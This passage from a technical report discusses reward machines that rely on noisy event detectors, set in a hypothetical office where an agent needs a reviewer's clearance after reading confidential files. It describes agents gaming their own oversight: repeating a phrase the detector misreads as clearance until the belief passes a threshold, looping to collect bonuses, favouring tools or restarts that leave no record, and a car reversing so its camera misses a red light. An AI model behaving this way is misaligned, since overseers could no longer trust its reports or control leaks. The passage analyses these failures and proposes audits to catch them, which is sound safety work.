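Parac and colleagues also learn the machine itself from noisy records, with a method called Prob-IRM. It draws ten possible event sequences from each noisy history. A logic program then searches for a machine that balances simplicity against the number of sequences it misclassifies. The agent trains on this machine. If the belief at the end of its episodes disagrees too much with how the episodes ended, the program learns a new machine and the agent restarts from scratch.

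They tested the method on three tasks in a grid office: fetching coffee, fetching both coffee and mail, and visiting four places in order. In three further tasks, a ball had to touch other moving balls in a given order of colours. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event could be wrong, and it was correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. When the agent had to fetch both coffee and mail, this applied to both the coffee and mail sensors.

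Agents trained with Prob-IRM did about as well as agents with a handwritten machine on nearly all of these tasks, though they took longer to learn. The exception was the task of visiting four places at 80%, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. An earlier learner that treated every label as correct did well on most tasks without noise but much worse with it. Recurrent networks without a machine failed all three office tasks, even with perfect sensors.

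Performance fell quickly on longer tasks. At 80%, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, somewhat worse on four, and very badly on five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful run without errors shrinks exponentially with task length. A ten-step office procedure would be well beyond this limit unless the detector were much better.

A machine that encodes the rule perfectly can be a poor choice when the detector is noisy. When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct handwritten one. With the handwritten machine, a little probability moved to "task finished" at every step, and this sometimes added up until the episode ended too early. That probability built up more slowly with the learned machine.

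The forerunner of this work, *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), used only the grid office and stored the agent's estimates in a table. It tested sensors with accuracy as low as 50%. At that accuracy, the method still worked on the simplest task when one sensor was noisy, but when every sensor was noisy, training did not finish within 24 hours. Parać and colleagues give 75% accuracy as a rough lower limit for reliable use. They also tried treating an event as certain once its probability passed a cut-off. At 80% accuracy, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every event, so the agents learned nothing.

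Prob-IRM depends on knowing for certain how each episode ended. The environment supplies this in a grid, but in the office somebody would have to know whether each job leaked confidential material, which is what the firm finds hard to observe.

The strongest case for tracking beliefs rather than a single state comes from the robot tasks in *RM-VLM*, where a vision-language model detects events from images. Parac and Ardon compared the success rates of four ways of tracking the machine state.

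| Task | Single state | Plain belief | Belief with constraints | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The plain belief did no better than the single state on any of these tasks. The improvement came from adding facts about the world, for example that a locked drawer cannot open, but even these could not make up for a bad detector. Closing and locking was the only task that required detecting a closed drawer and window, which the model labelled least reliably.

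Few facts of this kind hold in an office. One is that nobody can grant clearance while the review system is offline, and this fact would rule out some false clearances.

### Saying it again

An agent can also exploit a plain belief by staying in place or repeating an action, because the update counts each repeat as new evidence. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining robot that cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. It digs in a square that it thinks has a 30% chance of containing gold. If it digs there again, its belief that it has gold rises to 51%. After k digs the belief is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, although the square contains the same metal. Parac and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their method, but report little practical effect in their experiments. In their coffee example, an agent that stays at the coffee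 machine for two more steps raises its belief from 65% to 96%.

In experiments by Li and colleagues, a mining robot learned to dig in one square repeatedly, and a cleaning robot often stayed in the hallway while its belief that the kitchen was clean kept rising. The rewards in training came from the true events, so the robots earned nothing extra by doing this. But an approver who computes her scores from the belief would reward this behavior.

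Here is how that could go in the office. The agent finds a phrase that the detector takes for clearance with a probability of 40%, and writing it is free. If it is in u1, writing the phrase scores

0.9 × (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2.2) − 2.2 = 0.07

This is slightly more than the 0 for real clearance, so the agent writes the phrase. Writing it again raises the belief to 64%, then 78%. After eight repetitions the belief is 98%, and sending finally scores more than another repetition. The agent sends the report, although the true chance that it has clearance is still 40% at best. Each action was the best one for its step, so a myopic agent would do this too.

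Li and colleagues avoid the problem by not treating repeated reports as independent. For the mining robot, they updated the belief only the first time the robot dug in a given square. In three larger environments, they trained a neural network to predict the machine state from the whole history. With these methods, agents did nearly as well as agents with perfect labels in all four environments. However, training the network required the true machine states from 2,000 episodes per environment. Li and colleagues also warn that the network could be inaccurate for transitions that rarely appear in the data. This could affect leaks, which are hopefully rare.

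Something like the mining rule may be enough for an office. The approver can count evidence from the same source only once, so ten copies of a phrase count no more than one. This failure is also easy to spot in the logs, which show strings of near-identical messages just before a send.

Another of their results shows an agent exploiting its detector's blind spot. A simulated car had to fetch a package without running a red light, and its only camera faced forwards. When the program tracked a single machine state, the car often reversed through the junction. This kept the light out of the camera's view, so the program recorded no violation, although the true reward still included a delayed penalty. An office agent could similarly learn to prefer whichever tool keeps the poorest log.

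### Bonuses worth collecting twice

Suppose the approver goes back to the machine's plain rewards and adds a bonus of 2 each time a clearance moves the machine from u1 to u2 (read and cleared). Clearance is then worth 1.5 instead of −0.5. An agent with full-horizon training can clear, read another file, clear again and continue like this forever, for a return of

1.5 / (1 − 0.9²) = 7.9

Clearing once and sending the report gives a return of only 1.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.2. A deadline doesn't solve the problem, because even one extra lap before finishing raises the return to 4.9.

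A myopic agent in u2 still sends the report, since sending scores 3 and reading another file scores 0. But myopic training protects against this loop only because one step in the loop has a low score. If the firm gave the bonus for every clearance, needed or not, an agent that had read nothing would score 2 for asking and 1 for sending the thin report. Asking would leave the machine in u0, so even a myopic agent would ask for pointless clearances forever.

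A smaller bonus can prevent extra laps, but if it is too small, the agent may not ask for clearance. A myopic agent in u1 needs a bonus above 0.5 before it will ask, and a full-horizon agent starts doing extra laps when the bonus exceeds about 1.13. At a discount factor of 0.99, the upper limit drops to 0.56, which leaves a usable range of only 0.5 to 0.56.

Potential-based shaping removes the gain from going around a loop. With the usual potentials, the agent loses 0.92 on a loop that starts in u1. Shaping does not remove the gain from a forged clearance, because the agent sends the report and collects the real reward of 3 instead of going back to u1.

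A loop is easy to recognise from the number of clearances per finished report. In the office, that number should be close to one, and it would rise well above that if the agent were looping to collect bonuses. More jobs would also run out of time.

### Events and handovers that leave no record

A reward machine records only events that somebody has named. Parac and Ardon tested whether a language model could name them. In every run, it found all the events the tasks required, and 114 of the 120 machines it then wrote were equivalent to an expert's. The other six were malformed. But their task descriptions practically list the events, for instance by telling the agent to pick up a red box and then a green one. "Confidential material" is much more open-ended, because an agent can come across salaries in a screenshot, a search preview or an old email thread.

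If the machine misses a read of a confidential file, it stays in u0, and the agent can send a report full of salaries as if nothing in it were confidential. An overseer who also rates usefulness may then give the report a high score, and the agent learns to prefer sources that nobody has named. The firm can plant invented figures in its confidential files and search for them in reports sent from u0. Any match reveals a read that the machine missed. The search can find numbers and names but not a paraphrase such as "the directors are very well paid". The safest default is to count each use of a new tool as a read until someone has classified the tool.

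The machine's memory can also disappear between sessions. Suppose an agent reads the payroll file on Monday and saves a summary in its notes. On Tuesday the machine starts again in u0, and the agent sends a report based on the notes. The report leaks payroll data even though no detector made an error.

The agent can even come to seek out restarts. When the reviewer is away for the day, u1 is worth 0 and u0 is worth 1. If the approver treats a restart as an ordinary move from u1 to u0, the restart scores 0.9 and waiting scores 0. Under full-horizon training, restarting and then sending is also worth 0.9, even if the approver gives no credit for progress. A restart in effect clears the agent without the reviewer, so the agent itself should never be able to reset the machine.

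The same gap appears when agents work together. For example, one agent reads the file and sends a summary to a second agent, which mails it to a client. The first agent's machine is in u1, but that agent sends nothing outside, and the second agent's machine is in u0, where sending is allowed. This can happen through ordinary teamwork, without either agent planning it.

In both cases the firm can attach the memory to the material as well as to the agent. Anything an agent writes in u1 gets the label "not cleared", and opening it counts as a read, no matter who opens it or when. But labels spread, so if ten agents share a workspace, a single confidential read could soon put all ten in u1 and send the reviewer ten requests. Clearance should therefore apply to a document and its copies, so she only has to read it once. The firm can check for lost memory by tracing a sample of sent reports back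 to their sources across sessions and agents.

### Testing for these failures

A firm can look for most of these problems before it relies on the machine. It should first audit the detector separately in each machine state. The error rates that Parac and Ardon estimate for each event are a starting point, but they pool all the machine states, and the recorded runs come from a policy that was not rewarded for fooling the detector.

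Pooling error rates across states can hide the errors that matter. Suppose 500 of 10,000 steps are in u1, where the agent has an uncleared file, and the detector reports a false clearance on 10% of those steps but only 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.6%, which looks harmless despite the 10% rate in u1. An auditor has to check about 300 steps in each state to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when the true rate is 1%. The auditor also needs to repeat the audit during training, because the agent may discover new ways to trigger the detector.

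Next, the firm should compare the transitions that earned credit with the ones it can verify independently. For each move from u1 to u2 in a random sample, someone asks the reviewer whether she granted clearance. The answer must come from a source that the agent cannot edit and the detector does not use. A small, steady gap between credited and verified clearances suggests ordinary noise. If the gap widens as training goes on, the agent has probably learned to produce false clearances. The firm should also check the reviewer's records for clearances that the machine missed, since those cause honest agents to be punished.

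Finally, the firm can retrain the agent from the same starting point with progress credit removed. If false clearances then fall to the detector's ordinary noise level, the credit was causing them. If they stay just as common, the more likely causes are a weak detector or a habit the agent had before this training.

This comparison could mislead, because an agent without progress credit may just wait in u1 and so forge nothing. The firm should therefore have a person rate progress in the retraining run, without showing her the machine state after the step. It should then test both agents on the same set of half-finished jobs that start in u1, and count real clearances as well as false ones. It should also repeat each kind of training run several times, because a single agent may never have stumbled on the phrase that fools the detector.
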